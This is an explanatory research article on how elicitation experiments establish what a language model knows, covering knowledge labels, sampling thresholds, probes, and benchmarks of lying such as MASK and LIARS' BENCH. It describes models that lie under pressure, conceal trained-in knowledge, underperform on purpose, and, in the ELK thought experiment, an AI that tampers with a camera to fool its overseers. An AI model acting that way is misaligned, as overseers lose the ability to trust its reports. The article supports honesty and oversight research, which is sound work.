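# Establishing What a Model Knows in Elicitation Experiments

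## Why must an elicitation experiment establish what the model knows?

An elicitation experiment tests a procedure, called an elicitation method, for bringing out what a language model knows but does not state by default. The method can be as simple as rewording a question or as involved as training the model further. Researchers want such methods because a model's ordinary answers are a poor guide to the information it holds. Sometimes developers have even trained a model to conceal that information, as with the Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which have correct knowledge on sensitive topics. To tell whether a method worked, the experimenter needs good evidence of what the model knew before the method was applied. A knowledge label records whether a particular model knows the answer to a particular question. If the labels are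 wrong, the method's score will be wrong too, however careful the rest of the experiment is.

### Models, probes and scores

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The information the weights hold after training is the model's stored knowledge ("parametric" knowledge in many papers). The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and it can contain clues, so a right answer may come from the weights or from in-context inference, which means working the answer out from the prompt.

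A language model writes an answer one fragment of text at a time, either taking the most likely fragment at each step or drawing one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling answers to the same question many times shows how consistently the model gives the same answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question to study hidden knowledge, which is knowledge a model stores but does not express in its ordinary answers.

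In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, usually much shorter than the original training. The researchers then tried to recover the right answers from Bob's prompts with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, for example to tell true statements from false ones. If a probe trained on Alice's prompts still identifies the truth on Bob's, it has found information that contradicts the model's output.

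Researchers also have to grade the answers. A program that compares strings may mark "NYC" wrong when the reference answer is "New York City", so researchers often use a judge model, a separate language model that is given the reference answer. Judge models also make mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, reports that its automated grading agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time.

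Probes produce scores rather than true-or-false verdicts, and researchers usually measure the quality of those scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the probe orders three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ordering every pair backwards gives 0.

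### Truth, belief and statement

The facts, a model's beliefs and its answers can all differ. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the answerer believes. More exactly, an honest answer names the value that is most probable under the answerer's own picture of the world, given what the answerer has observed.

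Their illustration is a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong and the referee follows them, his decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that somebody bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, this time because of his own false belief. An answer can also be truthful but dishonest. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and has instructions to lie may well answer "Canberra".

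An answer key lists true answers, but elicitation aims to get a model to report what it believes. If a method gets a model to report a mistaken belief accurately, the method has worked, yet scoring against the key counts the answer as wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove, within their formal setting, that honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth. The key can therefore stand in for the model's belief only on questions the model is in a position to get right, and researchers have to establish which questions those are.

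Whether "belief" is the right word for a language model is disputed. People usually defend the word on practical grounds, as when we credit a dog with beliefs about unattended food because doing so predicts what the dog will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this works less well for a model that only produces text, because its only actions are its utterances, and when two of them contradict each other, it is not obvious which should count as the belief. The defence may work better for models that make decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which covers medical screening, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, reports that the probabilities a model states are fairly good measurements of its beliefs, especially in highly capable models.

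### The scoring problem

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to recall it when asked that question, and we can't distinguish these cases from accuracy alone. Likewise, when an elicitation method doesn't produce the right answer, either the method failed or the model didn't know the answer.

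A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let *k* be the share of the test questions whose answers the model knows, *r* the share of those known answers that the method recovers, and *g* the success rate of guessing on the rest. The accuracy that the experimenter observes is then

*a* = *k*·*r* + (1 − *k*)·*g*

and rearranging gives the quantity of interest, *r* = (*a* − (1 − *k*)·*g*) / *k*. Take a multiple-choice test with four options, so that *g* = 0.25, and an observed accuracy of 0.55.

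| Share known (*k*) | Share of known answers recovered (*r*) | Accuracy of a perfect method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

If the model knows half the answers, the method is fairly good, but if it knows four fifths of them, the same method misses more than a third of what the model knows. The observed accuracy rules out values of *k* below 0.4, since *r* cannot exceed 1, but it doesn't narrow *k* any further. Adding more questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of *a* but wouldn't help determine *k*.

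Researchers can rank two methods without knowing *k* if they test both on the same questions in the same model and the guessing rate is the same. The accuracies then differ by *k* times the difference in *r*, so the better method scores higher. But without *k*, the size of its advantage in *r* is unknown, and comparisons between models are unreliable, because a weak method used on a model that knows more can match a strong method used on one that knows less.

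Even the ranking of methods is unreliable if a method changes *g*. Suppose the model knows 60% of the answers and two methods each recover three quarters of them. One method adds a hint that helps the model rule out implausible options, which raises *g* from 0.25 to 0.40 and accuracy from 0.55 to 0.61. An experimenter who still assumes *g* = 0.25 will compute a recovery rate of 0.85 for that method and report an improvement in elicitation, although it recovered no more of the known answers than the other.

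*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a principle from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians use forced-choice tests to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers scores at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. Similarly, a model that knows 60% of the answers, avoids all of them and guesses on the remaining questions would score 0.10 on a test where pure guessing gives 0.25. But when the small models in that study were prompted to underperform, they drifted towards particular answer positions instead of steering away from correct answers. A score near chance therefore does not show that a model is ignorant.

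Mallen and colleagues deal with the problem by measuring a floor and a ceiling, the scores to expect from a method that recovers none, or all, of the model's knowledge. They report how much of the gap between the two a probe closes:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the hardest test, where probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probing method closed 75% of the gap. But on a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. Dividing by such a small gap gave recovery figures from −0.93 down to −8.43, which mean very little. The scale needs a model whose informed and misinformed answers differ substantially, and experimenters have to arrange for that in advance.

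### Where the problem arose

The best-known statement of the problem comes from AI safety research. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The AI would in some sense know about the tampering, because it had to take it into account to predict the footage. They ask how one could train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions about what the AI knows.

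Training the reporter on simple cases, where humans are sure what happened, does not ensure that it will answer honestly in complicated ones, because two kinds of reporter would pass this training equally well. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, whereas a "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only where the person is fooled. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

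The same gap appears when researchers want to score a method. Questions that are too hard for humans have no answer key, which Mallen and colleagues say makes experiments impractical in areas where human experts struggle. They instead use questions whose answers they have, and the hardest quarter stand in for questions that humans cannot check. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, limited its prize competition to questions "where the right answer is unambiguous and known by the model". In a thought experiment, researchers can stipulate that the model knows the answer, but with a real model they need evidence that it does.

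### What counts as knowing

Evidence that a model knows something depends on what counts as knowing, and researchers use at least four definitions. The simplest is that the model answers correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this definition to a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". A model can meet this definition with a lucky guess, because one correct answer to one wording is enough.

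A stricter rule requires consistency. Calderon and colleagues ask a model four questions about each fact, two in each direction (what did Oasis do at the Boardwalk, who played there first), and say that the model knows the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each question are right. They reason that knowledge should not depend on phrasing. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes memorising the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing that Paris is France's capital.

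Gekhman and colleagues measure what a model knows by how it ranks answers, since any single output depends on the wording of the question and the decoding method. They collect plausible answers, pair each correct one with each incorrect one, and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, a measure that closely resembles AUROC. The score can come from the probability the model gives to an answer, from asking the model whether the answer is true, or from a probe, so this definition makes knowledge relative to the scoring method.

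Finally, one can require the model to act on the fact, or at least to get its consequences right. Fierro and colleagues wonder whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Several philosophical accounts of knowledge support this requirement. Crispin Sartwell, for example, defines knowledge as true belief, but holds that a belief must cohere with a system of other beliefs and that a guess is not a belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applies a similar standard to facts that experimenters have put into a model, examining how far they generalise, how well they stand up to scrutiny and what they look like in the model's activations.

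These definitions can conflict even on easy facts. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Suppose it also ranks Berlin above all ten wrong cities offered in the first wording and above all but Hamburg in the second, and that it suggests a train to Berlin when someone in Munich asks for one to the capital. The model then knows the capital by the fill-in test and by its travel advice, does not know it by the consistency rule, and knows it to degree 0.95 by ranking. There is also no agreed standard for choosing among the definitions. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different ones.

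The choice of test for what the model knows directly affects *k*. Calderon and colleagues say that a model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact when given the original Wikipedia passage up to where the fact appears, which is a much easier test than their four questions. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet they failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Suppose a method reaches 70% accuracy on open-ended questions, where guessing hardly ever succeeds. If *k* is 0.96, the method has recovered about 73% of what the model knows, and if *k* is 0.70, it has recovered all of it.

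An elicitation experiment has to label facts as known or unknown using some evidence other than the model's default answer to the test question. The strictest definition of knowledge counts only what a model answers reliably when asked. An experiment that used it would label as unknown all the facts that the model has stored but does not state, which are the reason for running the experiment. The method would also have nothing to bring out for the facts labeled as known, because the model already gives them in reply to an ordinary question.

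## What behaviour shows that a model knows a fact?

The easiest evidence to get is the model's own answers, as long as the experimenter collects them under different conditions from the test. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may call the 1969 Moon landing a hoax, but say that it was real when asked as an ordinary assistant. The experimenter can then use the second answer to label what the model knew when it gave the first. This works when a model states a fact freely in one situation and withholds or contradicts it in another, but not when the model never gives the correct answer under any condition the experimenter tries.

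The first check is to ask the model neutrally, usually with a plain question that gives it no role to play and no incentive to answer falsely. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used this check in *Did you lie?* to build a set of about 5,000 honest and dishonest replies to trivia questions. They had another model remove questions whose reference answers were wrong or not unique. They then kept only the questions that each model under study answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A single right answer may be luck, so most researchers ask more than once.

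### Asking many times

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a grading procedure that several later studies have adapted. The study tested whether fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S on new facts makes it invent more answers, so the researchers had to know which facts were new to the model.

This version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers showed it four example questions with answers before each test question. They did this with ten random sets of examples. For each set, they recorded one answer without sampling, called the greedy answer, and sampled 16 more at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how much randomness sampling adds. At 0 the model always gives the greedy answer, and higher temperatures make unlikely answers more probable. The 170 answers to each question determined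 its grade.

| Grade | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

To test the grades, the researchers fine-tuned the model on other facts and checked which test questions it then answered correctly. When they stopped training at the point of highest accuracy, the model got 95–99% of the HighlyKnown questions right, 53–70% of the MaybeKnown, 6.5–14% of the WeaklyKnown and under 2% of the Unknown, depending on the training set. The grades evidently reflect real differences in how well the model knows the facts, although this test would miss any fact that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't bring out.

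A WeaklyKnown grade is doubtful evidence that a model knows a fact. One right answer in 170 keeps a question out of Unknown, and a model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has an 82% chance of at least one right answer in 170. Some questions, such as "What type of music does X play?", have few plausible answers. Of 7,516 questions of that form, only 3% were graded HighlyKnown, but 71% fell into the two middle grades. Lucky guesses of common genres would produce this pattern. So would strict grading, because the researchers accepted only exact matches with the reference answer. When they checked 100 answers that the program had marked wrong, ten were paraphrases of the reference, or broader or narrower versions of it.

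Later studies have mostly kept the sampling and changed the cut-offs. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 answers and calls a fact highly known if at least 85% of them are right, maybe known from 30% up, and weakly known below that. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) drops the middle two of the original grades, which gives cleaner labels but limits the test to facts that the model always or never gets right. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) counts a claim as known only if the model recalls it consistently, and uses the phrase "classified as known" because nobody can observe the model's knowledge directly.

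### Rewording the question

The ten prompts in the 2024 study used different sample questions but the same wording for the target question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They treated the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer.

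Testing more paraphrases can change a question's label from inaccessible to accessible but never back, so the share of persistent errors is only an upper bound on the share of questions the model can't be prompted to answer correctly. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.8).

When no instruction invited the model to admit uncertainty, 36% of the questions it answered wrongly were persistent, confident errors. When one of the instructions told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty made up nearly all the difference. The share of errors that rewording could correct rose only from 62% to 64%.

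A paraphrase may also contain a clue to the answer. To check for this, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer given the original question with its probability given each paraphrase, and found differences centred near zero. But under their rule, a question can count as accessible even if the model usually answers it wrong. Among the questions they called accessible, the median share of right answers across the paraphrases was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. The rule is therefore more reliable for identifying unknown facts than known ones.

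### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an experimenter asks a four-option question ten times, twice in each of five wordings, and must decide how many right answers count as knowing. The table gives the chance of misclassifying two kinds of guesser and two kinds of model that know the answer. One guesser picks afresh each time, and the other makes one guess per wording and repeats it. One knowing model is right 90% of the time in every wording. The other is right 95% of the time in four wordings but guesses in the fifth, which confuses it.

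| Right answers required | Guesser passes (new guess each time) | Guesser passes (one guess per wording) | Knowing model fails (90% in every wording) | Knowing model fails (confused by one wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 76.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 26.4% | 69.2% |
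| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 65.1% | 95.9% |

Requiring seven correct answers out of ten looks like the best rule here. Requiring all ten rejects most models that know the answer. Accepting one out of ten is tolerable for open questions but useless for multiple choice, because nearly every guesser passes. Adding options makes a guesser much less likely to pass. With ten options, the format of *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a model that guesses afresh each time would get six or more out of ten right about 0.015% of the time, compared with 2% for four options.

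The threshold should also depend on how much the model is likely to know. Suppose it knows the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and guesses once per wording on the rest. At a threshold of six, nearly all the known questions pass, but so do about 93 of the unknown ones, so almost half of the "known" labels are wrong. At seven, about 14 unknown questions pass.

All these figures assume that a model's guesses vary from one wording to the next. A model that picks option B whenever it is unsure will be right ten times out of ten on every question whose answer is B. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, it will pass any threshold on a quarter of the questions it doesn't know. Experimenters can prevent this by rotating the options, which leaves such a model with two or three right answers out of ten. Judge models can have the same bias. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*,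 an account of a 2026 lie-detection competition, describes asking the judge twice whether a reply was honest or deceptive, swapping the order of the two options the second time.

Rotating the answer options doesn't help when the model prefers an option for its content. A model that assumes every country's largest city is its capital will consistently be right about Peru and wrong about Turkey. Widespread misconceptions cause the same problem. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, and the trend reversed only with still larger models. An experimenter therefore can't distinguish a fact from a popular mistake by repeating the question, and needs an independent answer key.

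Grading errors matter more as the threshold rises. If a judge model wrongly rejects 5% of right answers at random, a model with perfect knowledge fails a ten-out-of-ten rule 40% of the time and a seven-out-of-ten rule about once in a thousand. But many grading errors are not random. If the reference answer is wrong, or the judge rejects a valid synonym, all ten answers get the same wrong mark, and further sampling won't correct the error.

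### Asking about related facts

A perfect score can overstate how firmly a model holds a fact. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompts, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until its prompt included messages from other speakers who agreed on Jacob Palis.

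Xu and colleagues suggest looking at a fact's neighbourhood, meaning the facts it presupposes, implies or commonly goes with. They wrote about eight neighbouring questions per fact and combined the results into a score:

*S* = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of right answers to the main question, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbours. If the model always gets the main question right and answers four neighbours correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, the score is 0.62. An ordinary average of the neighbours would give 0.725. As written, the formula gives zero if the model always gets even one neighbour wrong, so a well-known fact can score zero because of a single badly chosen neighbour.

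They then took facts that each of four models had answered with perfect consistency, and compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Under simulated pressure from another speaker, accuracy fell by 11–19% in the high group and by 23–29% in the low group, depending on the model. But a model that gives way to a confident false claim may still have the fact stored, and a low score can reflect ignorance of neighbouring facts rather than of the fact itself. The score seems more useful for ranking facts that a model already answers reliably than for deciding whether it knows them.

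### Telling a lie from a mistake

The MASK benchmark combines neutral, repeated and related questions. Each item has a proposition with a gap, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". One prompt pressures the model to fill the gap falsely, for example by asking for a press statement. Ren and colleagues then ask about the proposition three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions about related details. A judge model identifies the value each reply commits to, and vague replies such as "some people say" count as no commitment.

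If the neutral replies conflict, or show that the model doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief" and the item can't count as a lie. Otherwise, a pressured answer that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts is an error. A model that says 11.4% when asked neutrally and 4% in the press statement has lied, but one that says 4% both times is honest but mistaken. The consistency rule excludes most random guesses on yes-or-no questions, since a model answering at random would give the same answer five times in a row only once in 16.

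The "no belief" category also affects comparisons between models. Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of items and GPT-4o on 44.5%, but the smaller model's beliefs were accurate on only 23.0% of items, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o. A model with few stable beliefs has few it can contradict by lying. When Ren and colleagues excluded the items without a belief, larger models still tended to lie more, though the correlation was weaker.

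The procedure assumes that a model answers neutral questions sincerely. If developers have trained a model to conceal something in all ordinary conversation, it may give the same false answer to all five questions, and MASK would record that answer as its belief. A follow-up check on GPT-4o has a similar weakness. The researchers asked the model, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement was true, and its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. However, a model can stay in the role when it answers this question.

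LIARS' BENCH, a 2025 collection of honest and dishonest model responses, takes much the same approach. According to EleutherAI, its makers ask a model a question several times without pressure, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and label later statements that contradict it as lies. One part uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It keeps cases where the model answers correctly under several harmless framings but wrongly when the framing suggests harm, on the theory that the model is lying to prevent the harm.

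Cooney and colleagues audited those labels with a model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. It flagged 20% of the original test's answer keys as wrong, another 8% as ambiguous or as having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. Manual spot checks found a similar error rate. In the transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, the auditing model disagreed with the key on 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. One likely reason for the gap is that models change their answers more often on badly written questions, and the rule counts a change of answer between framings as a lie.

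Role-play is harder to label because it is not clear whose belief the label should record. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters who reject basic facts, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who denies that the Earth goes round the Sun. They define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, so the astronomer's denial counts as a lie. To establish the default belief, they draw five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and discard questions the assistant gets wrong.

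Cooney and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the model to know it is lying in the conversation where it lies. They warn that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case the astronomer's denial is not a lie. Asking the assistant more often in separate conversations can't settle this, because the question is what the model believes while it is playing the astronomer.

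## Can a model know an answer that it does not give?

A wrong answer shows what a model was likely to write in response to one prompt. It doesn't show that the right answer is missing from the weights, because the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text and writes only one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to Olympia.

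A long run of wrong answers is stronger evidence of ignorance, but not proof. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing the right answer each time, 1,000 samples will all be wrong 37% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, they will all be wrong 90% of the time. A thousand wrong answers therefore show only that the model very rarely writes the right one. Taking more samples doesn't help much, because a model that knows nothing will also eventually guess some right answers.

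### Ranking candidate answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how a model ranks a set of candidate answers, including ones it never writes. For each question they need a set of correct answers, *A*, which may contain several names for the same thing, and a set of plausible wrong answers, *W*. A scoring function *S* gives every candidate a number. Knowledge of the question is then

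*K* = (number of pairs in which *S*(correct) > *S*(wrong)) / (|*A*| × |*W*|)

where |*A*| and |*W*| are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition averages *K* over all wordings of the question, and a model has perfect knowledge of a fact if every pair is in the right order in every wording.

The researchers compute *K* with two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked to assess it. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations while the model processes the question and answer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score gives a higher average *K* than the best external score and the difference is statistically significant.

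One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Without Stellantis, one of the wrong candidates, there are two correct answers and three wrong ones, which make six pairs.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | Self-assessment | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
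| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Pairs in the right order | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| *K* | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than "BMW Group" or "BMW engines" but less likely to write it than "BMW", and it is less likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of the three wrong answers. Self-assessment gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a correct ordering. The probe ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones, so the model has perfect knowledge by the internal score, although it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. This measure of knowledge depends only on the order of the scores. The probe scored all five candidates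 below 0.5, so an experimenter using it as a true-or-false test with the usual cut-off would have rejected them all.

### How large the gap is

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book or which record label represents an artist. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had a judge model grade them, and added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it.

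The probe gave a higher *K* than every external score for all three models on all four topics. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, whose self-assessments already ranked answers well.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. The figure falls to 7.2% if we count only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the grading figures for the marriage questions imply roughly 200 or more different wrong candidates per question, and a random ranking would put the right answer first only about once in 200 questions.

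These figures show that a probe can use the model's activations to recognize the right answer when it is supplied, but an elicitation method may need the model to produce the answer unaided. When the researchers let the probe choose among the model's own 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the list raised it to 32.0%. Any method that works through prompts alone could therefore be unable to reach a ceiling based on the probe's rankings. The researchers also tested each question in a single wording to save computation, although their definition calls for several. They kept the test facts out of the probe's training data so that it could not simply learn them.

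### Why a top-five hit is weak evidence

Tao and colleagues look for "submerged" knowledge without a probe. Their measure, Hits@*k*, is the share of questions where the right answer is among the *k* fragments the model ranks as most likely. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, they report that Llama 3 8B's first choice was right 17.2% of the time, while the right answer was in its top five 57.9% of the time. But their top-five rates by subject popularity are 48.3% for popular subjects, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for the rarest, and no average of these reaches 57.9%.

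Even the lower figures overstate what the model knows, because the matching rule is loose. A fragment counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is "United Kingdom", the fragment "United" scores a hit even when the model was about to write "United States". The prompt also tells the model to say "unsure" if it doesn't know, and more than half of the DBpedia responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. When "unsure" ranks first, the model's best guess can rank no higher than second, so some of the rise from top one to top five comes from guesses that the prompt discouraged.

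In a stricter check, the researchers blocked the uninformative fragments and had the model complete its answer from the next most likely one. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% on popular subjects and from 5.1% to 7.6% on the rarest. Llama 3 70B had the biggest gain on DBpedia, from 11.2% to 23.0% on popular subjects. So blocking the fragments does recover some right answers, but far fewer than one would expect from the top-five figure.

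A model can begin with the correct first fragment and still give a wrong answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, took questions on which eight small models had failed to rank the correct first fragment top, and raised that fragment's score to the level typical of each model's successes. The models then began with the correct fragment 83–92% of the time, but gave the correct full answer in only 30.5–38% of cases.

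### Objections to hidden knowledge

Some apparent hidden knowledge comes from a badly placed threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe told valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO already reached 0.89. That difference was generally lower for invalid conclusions, though always high enough for the model to answer YES. Subtracting one fitted number from it raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8B version, the probe's advantage over the model's own scores was only 0.008.

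This objection applies to studies that compare a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers. It can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because subtracting the same number from every candidate's score doesn't change their order. The objection also comes from a task that tests reasoning from a prompt, not stored facts. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more relevant. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features such as length and format predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. Bare names differ less in such features than written conclusions do, but a probe could still use the remaining differences.

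A probe might also detect how hard the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared how well a model's own activations and those of other models predict whether its answers are right. On factual questions, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, and only where the models disagreed. *Inside-Out* keeps difficulty constant by comparing answers to the same question. That helps less if, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found, activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, and false answers built on such associations look much like true ones inside the model. Probes should then be least reliable on wrong answers with a real link to the question, such as BMW for the B58.

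The choice of probe also matters. Ruscio and Thompson used three methods to read the first fragment of the right answer from the models' middle layers. Each method found it in 23–43% of the failures, depending on the model, but all three found it in only 10–16%. An experimenter who uses one probe to label individual questions "hidden but known" would label many of them differently with another.

Evidence from behaviour avoids these problems. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before answering, can be switched on or off, so the stored knowledge is the same either way. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they had not given in up to 100 attempts with it off, and in some cases the share of questions answered correctly at least once nearly doubled. Most of the questions did not require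 several steps to answer. Even replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

Reasoning could also help a model guess better or work an answer out. To test this, Calderon and colleagues took the facts that models could not recall directly and separated those the models could supply in the original Wikipedia context from those they could not. In models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the first group but at most 20% of the second. The difference suggests that reasoning mostly brings out stored facts. Calderon and colleagues also interpret hidden knowledge as facts that the right context can bring out.

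### When the wording is the problem

A single question can miss a large part of what a model knows. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered 34% of factual queries when each was asked in one randomly chosen wording. The figure was 55% when a right answer to any of several paraphrases counted, and 71% when an algorithm searched for the best prompt with a similar meaning.

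The algorithm searches for prompts that make the right answer likely, so it may push the model towards an answer it doesn't know. When the researchers ran the same search for false answers, it succeeded 3.4% of the time. That low rate is reassuring, but the test is a little lenient because the model may have stored a true answer that competes with the false one. Asking the model whether a statement was true was much less reliable. Llama 2 accepted 36% of the false statements when agreeing with any one paraphrase counted as acceptance.

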